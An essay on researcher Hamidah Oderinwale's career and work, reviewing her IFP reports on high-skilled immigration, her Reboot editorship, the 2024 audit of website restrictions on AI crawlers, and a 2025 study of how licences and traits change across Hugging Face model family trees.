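# Hamidah Oderinwale: studies, writing and research on AI data and open models

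## Studies, policy work and editing at Reboot

Hamidah Oderinwale researches the data that AI models learn from and how openly shared models descend from one another. She studied computer science at McGill University in Montreal, wrote about immigration and science funding for a think tank in Washington, and joined the editorial board of Reboot, an online publication about technology, in 2024. People who follow AI policy are most likely to come across her name on one of three co-authored papers: a 2024 audit of the permissions that websites give to AI crawlers, a 2025 study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), a research agenda she wrote with Anna Kazlauskas.

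The papers are worth reading mainly because hard information on these subjects is scarce. AI companies now buy some of their data in deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data the least understood input to AI production. Much of the work Oderinwale and her co-authors have done on this problem is patient counting and classifying.

### Studies and early work

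The fullest account of her early career is *Hamidah Oderinwale*, a short biography on the website of the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where she was a fellow. The page is undated, but the newest report on it is from December 2024. IFP describes her as a computer science student at McGill interested in economics and the liberal arts, and as a fellow of Interact, a community for young people in technology. Interact selected her for its 2023 cohort.

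Two earlier jobs appear there without dates. She worked on Charity Elections, a project incubated by Giving What We Can in which school students vote on which charity receives a donation. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. She was also a research assistant at New York University's Decision Science Lab.

Oderinwale also received a grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme that funds individuals who have a project or show promise. According to IFP, she used the support to start a project for talented young people in Nigeria. Emergent Atlas, an unofficial directory of the programme's grantees, lists her in the twenty-first cohort, of 2022, and gives the grant's purpose as a visit to Nigeria and general career support. The two accounts are compatible, since the project could have started with the visit, but the directory is the only source for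 the date.

Emergent Ventures has two other connections to her career. Emergent Atlas lists IFP's founders, Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp, as 2021 grantees, and Reboot names the programme among its funders. The overlap is relevant to her policy work. The directory lists many teenagers whose grants have no purpose beyond "general career support", and in 2024 IFP published, under her name, the case for backing people before they have a record.

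In autumn 2024 she was a Community Scholar at Building 21, a space for independent research at McGill. Her project there started from the problem that machine learning experiments involve randomness, so a second researcher who follows the same steps may get a different result. In *Streamlining data provenance*, Oderinwale (2024) proposed making it easier to document where data comes from and what happens to it on the way into a model. She cited accountability as one reason and argued that reproducible work also makes training easier and more precise. By this time she had joined the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the datasets behind leading models and who produced the 2024 audit.

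It is unclear whether Oderinwale has graduated. She introduced herself to Reboot's readers in 2024 as a McGill student, and the Hugging Face study of August 2025 still lists McGill as her affiliation. On the research agenda, first posted in October 2025, she and Kazlauskas both list Open Data Labs, and a copy dated August 2026 has the same affiliation. The change is consistent with her having finished or left her studies in 2025, but it doesn't show that she earned a degree, and neither IFP nor Reboot reports that she has one.

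### Two reports for the Institute for Progress

IFP works on innovation policy, meaning how a country funds science, builds things and attracts people who can do both. Oderinwale told Reboot that she was a non-resident fellow at IFP, focusing on high-skilled immigration and on metascience, the study of how scientific institutions and their funding work. IFP lists two reports under her name. It is unclear whether she had co-authors, because the list gives only titles and dates, and the "we" in both reports may just be house style.

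The first, IFP's *The Talent Scout State* (May 2024), argues that the United States has visas for people who have already succeeded but very little for people who are about to. Universities generally want full tuition from foreign students, so they have little reason to look for gifted school-leavers abroad who cannot pay. After graduation, the main work visa for skilled graduates is the H-1B, which requires an employer as sponsor. When petitions exceeded the yearly cap, the government held a lottery that took no account of applicants' promise. IFP cites an estimate by the economists Beine, Peri and Raux that only about 20% of foreign-born master's graduates of American universities stay in the country, and about 10% of those with a bachelor's degree. Officials do assess the individual for the O-1 visa, which is for "extraordinary ability", but they look for contributions that the applicant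 has already made.

Most of the evidence that officials could do better comes from research on medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Ruchir Agarwal, Patrick Gaulé and their co-authors found that each extra point in the contest predicted 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. They also found that medallists who moved to the United States were two to three times as productive as equally talented ones who moved to Britain, and six times as productive as those who stayed in their home country. In their survey, 66% of medallists dreamed of studying in the US but only 25% did, and money was the main barrier.

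The sixfold gap needs careful interpretation because two people with equal scores at eighteen may still differ in ambition, family wealth, or whether they want to do research at all, and those who get into an American university have passed further selection. The survey helps IFP's case here, because it shows that many who stayed away had wanted to come. Some of the gap surely comes from the place itself, with its richer laboratories and many able colleagues. It is unclear how much, though, and a government that planned on a sixfold gain would probably get less.

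IFP's first proposal was to expand the Early Career STEM Research Initiative, which the State Department had run since summer 2021. The initiative pairs organisations that may sponsor J-1 exchange visas with companies that can host researchers. The J-1 has no cap, but many holders must return home for two years when their programme ends. IFP wanted the State Department to revise the Skills List, which sets out the countries and skills to which this requirement applies. It also wanted agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to adopt a formal procedure for requesting waivers, as the Department of Defense had already done.

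The second proposal was to experiment. Experts could write letters vouching for an applicant's potential as well as past work, as they do for one route to Britain's Global Talent Visa. Congress could replace the H-1B lottery with a ranking by skill or promise, and the large number of visas would provide good sample sizes. The State Department could post talent scouts at consulates who could refer candidates for visas. For the Department of Defense, IFP cited the precedent of Operation Paperclip, which brought German scientists to America after the Second World War. It is an odd choice, since Paperclip sought experts whose value was already clear, and the difficulty with young people is that their value is not yet clear.

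IFP admitted that difficulty, calling research on predicting talent "still nascent". It proposed running several methods side by side, tracking what became of the people chosen, and adjusting. This seems right, but scientific careers take decades to judge. A visa experiment would have to rely for years on early signs such as publications, and IFP itself warns against optimising too hard for such metrics.

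Britain and Japan had acted first. Since May 2022 Britain has offered a High Potential Individual visa to recent graduates of fifty top foreign universities, for at least two years and without an employer's sponsorship. In April 2023 Japan opened a similar two-year visa to graduates of the top hundred. Both countries select applicants by university, which is easy to check but leaves the choice to admissions offices, and a student who could not afford a famous university gains nothing from either visa. IFP's third proposal, which concerns those students, is that more private American universities should admit foreigners regardless of their means and cover their full financial need, as only seven institutions did at the time, and that philanthropists should pay for olympiads and scholarships. By one estimate in the report, easing financial constraints on top overseas talent could raise the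 world's scientific output in future cohorts by 42%.

IFP's *Maximizing the Scientific ROI from International PhDs* (2024), published seven months later, is about people already in the country. As of 2022, almost 15,000 international students a year earned STEM doctorates at American institutions. Two rules hinder them after they graduate. Many hold J-1 visas and face the two-year return requirement. Much of the federal money for young scientists is also restricted to citizens and permanent residents, which excludes temporary visa holders even if their petitions for permanent residence have been approved and they are waiting in the queue.

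To measure the second problem, IFP sorted a decade of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, by who could apply for them. From 2012 to 2021, programmes restricted to citizens and permanent residents paid for 42,758 projects at about $5.26 billion, while programmes open to everyone paid for 4,896 at about $527 million. IFP's headline figure is that 91% of grants for postdocs (researchers in the first years after a doctorate) went through restricted programmes. On these totals, 91% is the share of the money and the share of projects is just under 90%, but the difference hardly matters. A more serious limit is that the figures show only who could apply, not what share foreigners would have won in an open contest.

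According to the report, the restriction also gives the head of a laboratory on a tight budget a reason to prefer a candidate with a fellowship over the one whose interests fit best, because the laboratory has to pay a postdoc who cannot apply for one. A foreign postdoc who is hired depends on the supervisor's grant, and so on the supervisor's choice of topic. IFP cites a 2020 survey by the journal *Nature* in which 15% of international researchers drew more than half of their funding from their own grants, compared with 38% of native-born researchers. Early awards also raise the chance of later ones, so the disadvantage can grow over a career.

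IFP made two recommendations. The first is that the agencies open their fellowships to temporary visa holders. The report says this needs no new law, because the restrictions on the awards it covers are the agencies' own policy. The second is that whenever a J-1 holder wins federal research money, the funding agency automatically file a statement asking the immigration authorities to waive the two-year return. Without the first change, few J-1 postdocs would hold an award that qualifies them for the second. IFP compared the NIH, where 9% of grants to early-career researchers are open to people without permanent residence, with Australia's medical research council, where 48% are.

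A serious objection is that, if the budget stays the same, each fellowship that goes to a visitor is one fewer for the citizens who now have these fellowships to themselves. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) stresses that domestic talent is crucial to the American workforce, above all in national security research, where some jobs require citizenship, and that the country could do considerably better at developing it. Reserving fellowships for citizens is one way to do that.

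In reply, IFP concedes that some programmes for native-born scientists are reasonable but argues that nine tenths of the money is far too much. That answers someone who defends the present split, but it fits poorly with IFP's recommendation to open eligibility to all qualified researchers. Reserving a share for citizens and opening the rest to everyone would fit the concession better, though IFP did not suggest how large that share should be.

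The return rule that the waiver lifts also serves other countries. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013) describes how governments that fear losing their most talented people try to bring them back, most commonly by making fellowship money conditional on return. IFP argues in both reports that the same scientist achieves more in America and that this benefits science everywhere, but a government that paid for the scientist's education may disagree.

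Both reports also assume that foreign researchers want to stay. That was a fair assumption in 2024, as IFP put the share of international doctoral graduates who intended to stay at 70% or more. By August 2025, the Federation of American Scientists was holding a briefing on scientists leaving the country, and IFP's immigration counsel, Amy Nice, was one of the speakers.

### Reboot

Jasmine Sun and Jessica Dai founded Reboot in 2020 as undergraduates. Mostly with volunteers, Reboot publishes a newsletter of essays and interviews and a print magazine called *Kernel*, and holds author talks and book clubs. It started an editorial board in 2023, and Oderinwale joined in the board's second year as one of six new editors. Reboot described the job as shaping the publication's coverage and taking pitches from people who wanted to write for it.

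In her introduction to readers, she wrote that she was a fan of personal websites and spent time writing on her own and reading other people's. She named the sites of Eric Zhang and Cristobal as recent favourites. She was also interested in the tools that research needs today, which she associated with the Knowledge Futures Group, a non-profit that builds software for scholarly publishing. That summer she had read *Field Notes on Science & Nature*, a collection edited by Michael Canfield in which natural scientists write about how they take notes.

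She also hoped to explore tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Her examples were how biologists come up with research questions, how engineers develop craftsmanship, and how theorists decide that work is beautiful. Her project at Building 21 in the same year was similar, since notebooks and data documentation are both attempts to record what a researcher would otherwise keep in memory. Other people can check or repeat only what is recorded.

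Reboot's stated purpose changed while Oderinwale was on the board. It had been to reimagine "techno-optimism" for a better collective future, an aim that went back to Sun's 2021 manifesto, *take back the future!*, which made a progressive case for technology. On 27 July 2025 Reboot released a talk in which Sun gave up the word "techno-optimism". In Reboot's *By And For Technologists* (2025), she explained that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had since published his own techno-optimist manifesto, in which anyone who slows growth and profit is the enemy, and that his version had won. The board was tired of explaining that it meant something else. Sun was also disturbed to find that some people in senior positions in Silicon Valley thought humans should simply hand over to AI as a worthy successor.

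The new mission was to be "a publication by and for technologists". Sun defined a technologist broadly, as anyone who shapes technology towards their own goals, including software engineers, company founders and people who build small apps at home. She called the change a clarification more than a shift. That seems fair as regards values, since by optimism she had always meant that people can decide what their tools are for. More changed in practice, as Reboot more than doubled its rates, to $750 for a newsletter essay, and asked for pieces by people with first-hand experience of their subject.

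Sun based that preference partly on tacit knowledge, arguing that people who work closely with a tool know where it fails and are harder to fool with hype or doom. Tacit knowledge had been Oderinwale's theme the year before. Sun thanked her and ten others for discussion and input, but that is not enough to credit her with the idea, since Reboot had published writing by practitioners from the start.

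The acknowledgement shows that she was still taking part in the board's discussions in July 2025. She seems to have worked more on the board's general business than on the magazine, as *Kernel*'s editor-in-chief, Jacob Kuppermann, did not list her in the core team for the fifth or sixth issue. He credited Kevin Baker, Morry Kolman, Hannah Scott and Connie Liu for the fifth, in July 2025, and in *KERNEL SEASON IS HERE* he named Shira Abramovich, Scott, Liu and Tiny Lei for the sixth, in 2026. Reboot's "about" page doesn't show whether she still serves, because the editors it lists are the six Reboot introduced in 2023, before she arrived.

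### Terms in her research on AI

Training data is the text, images, sound or other records from which an AI model learns. Researchers count it in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. The data commons is data that anyone can collect and reuse, above all the open web. Alek Tarkowski (2025), in a white paper on open-source AI, uses the phrase more narrowly and distinguishes the commons from data that is merely open. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it and on what terms others may use it. A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. An open model is one whose parameters other people can download and adapt. A licence states the terms on which people may use, change and pass on a model or dataset.

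## The 2024 audit of website permissions for AI training

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reported that websites were rapidly restricting crawlers, the automated programs that collect web pages for search engines, archives and AI training. The paper came out in July 2024, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it later that year. Oderinwale is the fifth of its 49 authors.

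The authors worked as the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of independent and academic researchers who volunteer their time. The Initiative has more than 50 contributors in 15 countries, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI training can undermine the open web*. A Mozilla fund supports the Initiative.

Oderinwale is listed first among the paper's "Top Contributors", after four team leads: Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari, Ariel Lee and Campbell Lund. According to the contributions statement, she, Mahari and Lund led the design of the process for annotating terms of service, and she helped design the process for labelling what service each website provides. The statement doesn't list her under the robots.txt analysis or the forecasts, which produced most of the paper's headline numbers.

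This seems to be her only paper with the Initiative. She did not co-author its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), which dealt with dataset licences. She also did not co-author the position paper *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) or the December 2024 audit of text, speech and video data (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024).

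### How the audit worked

The audit covers about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Developers made all three by filtering Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that goes back to 2008. The researchers took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each collection. The three lists overlap, so they contain about 3,950 distinct domains, half of them news sites. The researchers then drew 10,000 more at random from the ten million domains that appear in all three collections.

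Fourteen paid workers in six countries visited all the large domains and 2,000 of the random ones. They recorded whether each site had a paywall, advertisements, images or video, and looked for its terms of service. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms from January 2016 to April 2024.

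Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may visit. Its rules can name individual crawlers, such as GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Rules marked with an asterisk apply to every crawler without a rule of its own. The convention dates from the 1990s, and compliance is voluntary.

Terms of service are harder to count because each site words them differently. The authors first tried to sort them by whether they contained a given policy, but too many had conditions or exceptions. They settled on ordered categories, from no restriction to an unconditional ban on both crawling and AI use, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, do the sorting. When they compared its results with their own reading of 100 sites, the model scored 0.89 on crawling and AI. Those 100 sites came from the random sample, so the score is little evidence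 of how well the model read the longer terms that a large newspaper is likely to have.

### What the audit found

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three collections came from domains that fully blocked an AI organisation in robots.txt. By April 2024 the share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% within a year, and among the news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The increase came right after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, the names that let a site refuse AI training without disappearing from search results.

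Terms of service restricted 45% of C4. This figure is based on a process Oderinwale helped design, and it is much less certain than the robots.txt figures. For C4, the terms of service estimate is 43.2%, plus or minus 15.2 points, while the robots.txt estimate is 5.0%, plus or minus 1.5 points. Much of the 45% probably has little to do with AI, since many sites had banned crawling for years and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024.

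Sites restricted some companies' crawlers much more than others. The largest C4 domains barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their tokens, Anthropic's and Common Crawl's from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta's from 4.1%. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many site owners hadn't heard of the less famous crawlers or couldn't keep their lists of blocked crawlers up to date.

The audit counts a domain as restricted if it fully blocks any one of the listed organisations, so the headline figure can overstate how much any single organisation has lost. Suppose a corpus has 100 tokens from four sites. Site A has 20 tokens and blocks only OpenAI, site B has 10 and blocks only Common Crawl, site C has 10 and blocks everyone, and site D has 60 and blocks no one. The audit would count 40% of this corpus as restricted, but OpenAI has lost access to 30%, Common Crawl to 20% and Meta to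 only 10%. The measure can also understate restrictions. If site D closed all but one of its directories, its 60 tokens would still count as open.

For the largest C4 domains, the headline figure is 28%, only about two points above OpenAI's own 25.9%. It therefore describes OpenAI's position well but Meta's poorly, since Meta's crawler could still visit sites that account for about 24 of those 28 points. The paper's main text counts the Internet Archive among the AI organisations, while an appendix leaves it out. This inconsistency can hardly affect the 28% figure, because blocks on OpenAI already account for nearly all of it.

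Pages labeled "restricted" can still be available in older datasets. C4, for example, consists of text from pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019, and anyone can still download it. A site that closed its robots.txt in 2024 mostly blocked future visits from crawlers that obey the file, which is why the audit raises concerns about the freshness of training data as well as its quantity.

### Why the two signals disagree

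Many sites set different rules in robots.txt than in their terms of service, partly because robots.txt allows fewer distinctions. In its terms, a site can allow research and forbid commercial use, or forbid only competing products. In robots.txt, it can only allow or block a named crawler, regardless of how the crawler's operator uses the pages. A site that wants to keep out companies may therefore block academics and archives too.

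Others made mistakes, and on 4.5% of sites the owner had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic did not recognise, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Longpre and colleagues also describe sites with anti-crawling terms but no robots.txt file (35.1%) and sites with a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms (20.3%). It is unclear what these are percentages of, but they can hardly be shares of all the tokens from the largest C4 domains, since the researchers found that almost none of those domains still lacked a robots.txt file or terms.

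Neither robots.txt nor a site's terms of service shows what crawlers do. Most crawlers ignore terms of service, according to Longpre and colleagues, though a site may be able to enforce its terms in court. The evidence on robots.txt is mixed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, cites findings that scrapers comply less as the rules get stricter and that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. These findings can both be true if the big companies' training crawlers comply more often than the programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that the AI search company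 Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers on sites that had blocked its declared one.

### The forecast and later measurements

The audit also included a forecast for the next year, made with SARIMA, a statistical method that extends a series from its own past values, past errors and repeating patterns. It predicted that by April 2025 robots.txt files would fully restrict a further 2–4% of all tokens, and a further 7–11% of those in the largest domains. Added to the 2024 figures, the first increase would bring the restricted share of the three collections to roughly 7–11%. The forecast was based on little evidence, because nearly all of the earlier rise was a single jump after the new crawler names appeared.

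Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the prediction in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They took FineWeb-Edu, another collection filtered from Common Crawl, and removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, which is within the predicted range. But they used a different collection and list of crawlers from the audit, and had no 2024 figure for comparison. The audit had already estimated 6.6% for RefinedWeb in April 2024, with a margin of 2.3 points, so 8% would also be compatible with hardly any growth.

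Fan and colleagues then measured how losing the blocked pages affected models. They trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with those pages and one without. The two scored about the same on tests of general knowledge, averaging 42.5 with the pages and 42.8 without. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well changed almost nothing, probably because other sites repeat the news. But adding blocked medical sites back late in a longer training run raised the score on one biomedical test from 61.4 to 63.0.

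Longpre and colleagues had warned that restrictions would "severely hamper" the scaling of training data. The experiment is evidence against the idea that every lost page makes a model worse, but it is a weak test of their warning, because a model that needs only 100 billion tokens doesn't run short of text when 8% of a huge collection is removed.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, rising to 25.2% among the top thousand. Using files archived by Common Crawl, they also found that blocking of AI crawlers had grown since 2023 while blocking of Google's search crawler stayed flat. The forecast therefore seems to have been right about the direction, but levels are much harder to compare. Longpre and colleagues cite a September 2023 count in which almost 35% of the top thousand sites blocked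 GPTBot. The lower figure two years later surely reflects a different list or definition rather than a decline in blocking.

Sites now appear to block different companies' AI crawlers at more similar rates. In the 2025 sample, 10.6% of sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, 9.1% Anthropic's and 8.9% Google's. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* reversed the earlier pattern by allowing OpenAI's crawler but blocking other AI crawlers, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those that a media-rating site judged highly factual blocked GPTBot, against 3.7% of those it judged least factual. Longpre and colleagues had expected crawlers that obey the rules to lose access to news, and those crawlers appear to be losing the more factual outlets first.

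### Who sets the signal now

Ordinary websites still rarely opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) had opted out. Popular sites did so 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. The gap was similar in the 2024 audit, where 26.5% of the largest domains and 3.4% of randomly chosen ones had restrictive robots.txt files.

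Many website owners had not chosen to opt out themselves. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, writes its customers' robots.txt files and now adds a line refusing AI training by default. This template produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. The line appeared on nearly all of a small sample of shops between August and September 2026, so a single software release probably more than quadrupled the Czech rate in a few weeks. Forecasts based on past trends could not have predicted this. The default also complicates the word "consent" in the 2024 paper's title, although Longpre and colleagues warned that website administrators are imperfect stand-ins for content owners.

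Lawenda also found that lists of sites made from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and sites that block it drop out of its archive. In Slovakia, such a list missed about a third of the opt-outs. The 2024 audit probably missed fewer, since its collections came from crawls made before most of the blocking began, but a new audit of newer collections would undercount refusals.

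The audit proposed that sites should be able to state how others may use their pages, not only who may visit, and robots.txt has since changed in that direction. In 2025 Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which let a site add a line to robots.txt that permits search and refuses AI training. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has also asked the owners of new domains whether it should block AI crawlers in its network. Such a block is stronger than a request, but it does not appear in robots.txt, so studies that examine only those files miss it.

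No common standard has replaced robots.txt. In *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues (2026) surveyed about four million domains and found that robots.txt was still dominant, with newer files such as ai.txt only emerging. Cardillo (2026) wrote in a June draft proposal for ai.txt that website operators still had no standard way to tell machines their policies on AI.

The law has moved further in Europe. EU copyright law lets developers mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. What counts as a valid reservation is still disputed. The European Commission consulted on acceptable formats from December 2025 but, as Lawenda notes, had published no list by October 2026. In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, a court in Amsterdam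 held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough to reserve rights. Many of the sites that the audit counted as restricted had such files.

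## The study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face

After the 2024 audit of text that goes into AI models, Oderinwale's next large study examined how developers adapt finished models made by others. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced how licences, languages and other traits change from one model to the next. They found that many traits change in a consistent direction. The data support this finding fairly well, but the paper's explanations for it are weaker, especially for licences.

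A note on the paper lists Laufer and Oderinwale, but not Kleinberg, as equal contributors. Laufer was a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, and Kleinberg is a computer scientist at Cornell. Emergent Ventures and the Carina Fund supported Oderinwale's part. The paper came out as a preprint in August 2025, and NeurIPS listed a version that year. Oderinwale still cited the preprint in 2026.

### Model family trees

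Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers on Hugging Face start from someone else's model. Fine-tuning changes an existing model's parameters by training it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that a developer trains without changing the original ones. Quantization stores each parameter with less precision, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. A merge combines the parameters of two or more models.

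A base model and all the models recorded as derived from it form a family tree. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Some other trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. Thirteen quantized versions and five fine-tunes came directly from Granite 3.1, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants. Quantized models rarely have descendants, probably because developers prefer to start further training from the full-precision version.

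The researchers could trace these trees because developers can tag a new model with the name of its parent. They collected the tags through Hugging Face's programming interface, along with each model's licence, task and languages. They also collected the model cards, which describe what a model is for, how well it performs and what its risks are. About two thirds of the models had a card. Half of the cards were shorter than about 240 words, and the longest had 2.8 million.

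Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) had called for a map like this a few months earlier, in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. They illustrated the idea with about 63,000 models and noticed that merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. They mainly wanted to fill the gaps in the map, partly by inferring a model's history from its parameters. Laufer and colleagues relied on what developers had recorded and asked how traits pass from parent model to child.

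### Family resemblance

The study treats a model's metadata, meaning its tags and other short labels, as a stand-in for DNA. To compare two models, the researchers turned each one's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each of the most common terms in the collection. Each number is how often the term appears in that model's metadata, divided by the fraction of models that have the term. This weighting, called TF-IDF, makes a rare term that two models share count for more than a common one.

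The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists term by term, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the models have no terms in common.

Models in the same tree were considerably more alike than random pairs. More surprisingly, two fine-tunes of the same parent generally resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. This suggests that fine-tunes depart from their parents in a common direction, because random changes would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If a parent has four traits and one changes at random in each of two children, each child still shares three traits with the parent, but the children usually share only two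 with each other. If the same change occurs in both children, such as a switch from the parent's licence to Apache 2.0, they share all four traits with each other and three with the parent.

However, the tags that name the parent could produce part of this result. Every recorded fine-tune of a base model has such a tag, but the base model does not. For example, a parent's metadata might have two terms, and its two children might have the same two terms plus the parent tag. If all the terms have equal weight, the similarity between the siblings is 1, but the similarity between parent and child is 2/√6, or about 0.82, even though the licence, languages and task are the same.

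The effect in the real data is surely smaller, because metadata contains many more terms and the parent's own record includes its name. But the paper doesn't mention removing the tags, so it is unclear how much smaller. Popular parents may increase the effect. The 500 children of one model would form 124,750 sibling pairs, so large families dominate the sample, and the names of popular parents are also the most likely to be among the common terms that the measure counts.

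Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern with five other measures, three of them based on model cards. Cards have a similar problem, though, because software generates many of them, and sibling models made with the same software will have similar text.

Horwitz and colleagues predicted a model's licence from the most common licence among its siblings and were right 85% of the time, compared with 49% when they used the most common licence overall. This evidence doesn't depend on comparing tags that name the parent. It confirms that siblings tend to share licences, but not that they are closer to each other than to their parent. Changes in individual traits are better evidence for a common direction.

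### Languages, documentation and tasks

The paper's mutation rate measures how much a trait changes between parent and child. For each pair, it is the fraction of all the values listed by either model that only one of them lists. If a parent lists English, French, German and Chinese and the child keeps only English, they share one language out of four, so the rate is 3/4. The researchers then averaged the rate over all pairs. A model has only one licence and one task, so for these traits the average is the share of children that differ from their parent.

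Fine-tunes listed far fewer languages than their parents, and the changes overwhelmingly favoured English. These two findings overlap because the researchers logged a change from every language the fine-tune dropped to every language it listed. In the example above, this gives three changes towards English, although the parent already supported it. Over 75% of the models that list any language list English, so the language that remains will usually be English.

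It's also unclear how much ability the models lost, because the tags include only what developers chose to report. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English, even if the model still handles French well. Laufer and colleagues suggest that demand for English-language products explains the drift, and note that they saw no comparable drift towards Chinese despite the growing number of Chinese models.

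Derivative models also had thinner documentation. When both models in a pair had a model card, the child's card was on average about half as long as the parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Some of the shortening is harmless, since a child's card can refer readers to the parent's for most details. There is also a selection effect, because developers probably prefer to build on well-documented models, so the models that become parents have unusually long cards.

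*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download records, reports a more worrying trend. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. This measure is narrower than the length of a model card, but it tracks changes over time and gives more weight to models people use.

The task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed one ordering of tasks. This ordering runs roughly from extracting features of text or sound, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesized that it might repeat the stages in which developers train a model.

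Later work with the same dataset makes the hypothesis look less useful for explaining how models gain new abilities. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) found that fine-tuned models mostly kept the task of the model they came from. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generation models (0.2%) were vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. About 60% of vision-language models had no recorded parent, and most of the rest came from other vision-language models. Image handling therefore seems to have spread mainly through new base models and their descendants, and very little through gradual changes to text models.

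### Whether licences become more permissive

The study's boldest claim is about licences. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use as long as certain notices stay in place. A copyleft licence, such as GPL-3.0, also allows changes, but anyone who distributes a changed version must do so on the same terms. Other licences restrict what people may do with a model. OpenRAIL licences forbid specific uses, some Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models have their own licences.

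The licence changed in 14.98% of the 320,065 inheritances, or about 48,000 cases. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, the researchers drew an arrow in the direction most of the changes went. The ordering that best fitted these arrows matched 132 of the 140 (94%) and 84% of the individual changes. Gemma came first, followed by two Llama licences and two OpenRAIL ones. GPL-3.0 and a general Creative Commons label came last.

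Laufer and colleagues wrote that if the licence changes were random, no ordering of the licences could match more than about half of them. This baseline is too low, because they chose the ordering after seeing the changes. With three changes among three licences, some ordering always matches at least two. Even if the changes form a circle, from A to B to C and back to A, the order A, B, C matches the first two.

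Still, 94% is far too high to be luck. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order 20 licences, and each has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ of matching at least 132 of 140 random arrows. The chance that at least one would match that many is therefore less than one in 100 billion.

The meaning of the ordering is less clear. The paper describes a drift from restrictive and commercial licences towards "permissive or copyleft" ones, but moving from MIT to GPL-3.0 adds obligations. The last eight licences in the ordering also include a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and an OpenRAIL licence. Some of the order was also nearly inevitable. Developers have little reason to put Google's Gemma licence on a model that doesn't derive from Gemma, so child models can lose this licence but will rarely gain it. The Gemma licence would probably have come near the top even if developers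 had no preference for openness.

Some of the changes look like breaches. Gemma's terms require anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the agreement, but the licences that most often replaced it were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such requirement. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that the drift departs from upstream terms "at times". In the abstract that NeurIPS lists for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, this became "often in violation". The preprint's wording is safer because the study counted licence changes without checking each one against the parent model's terms.

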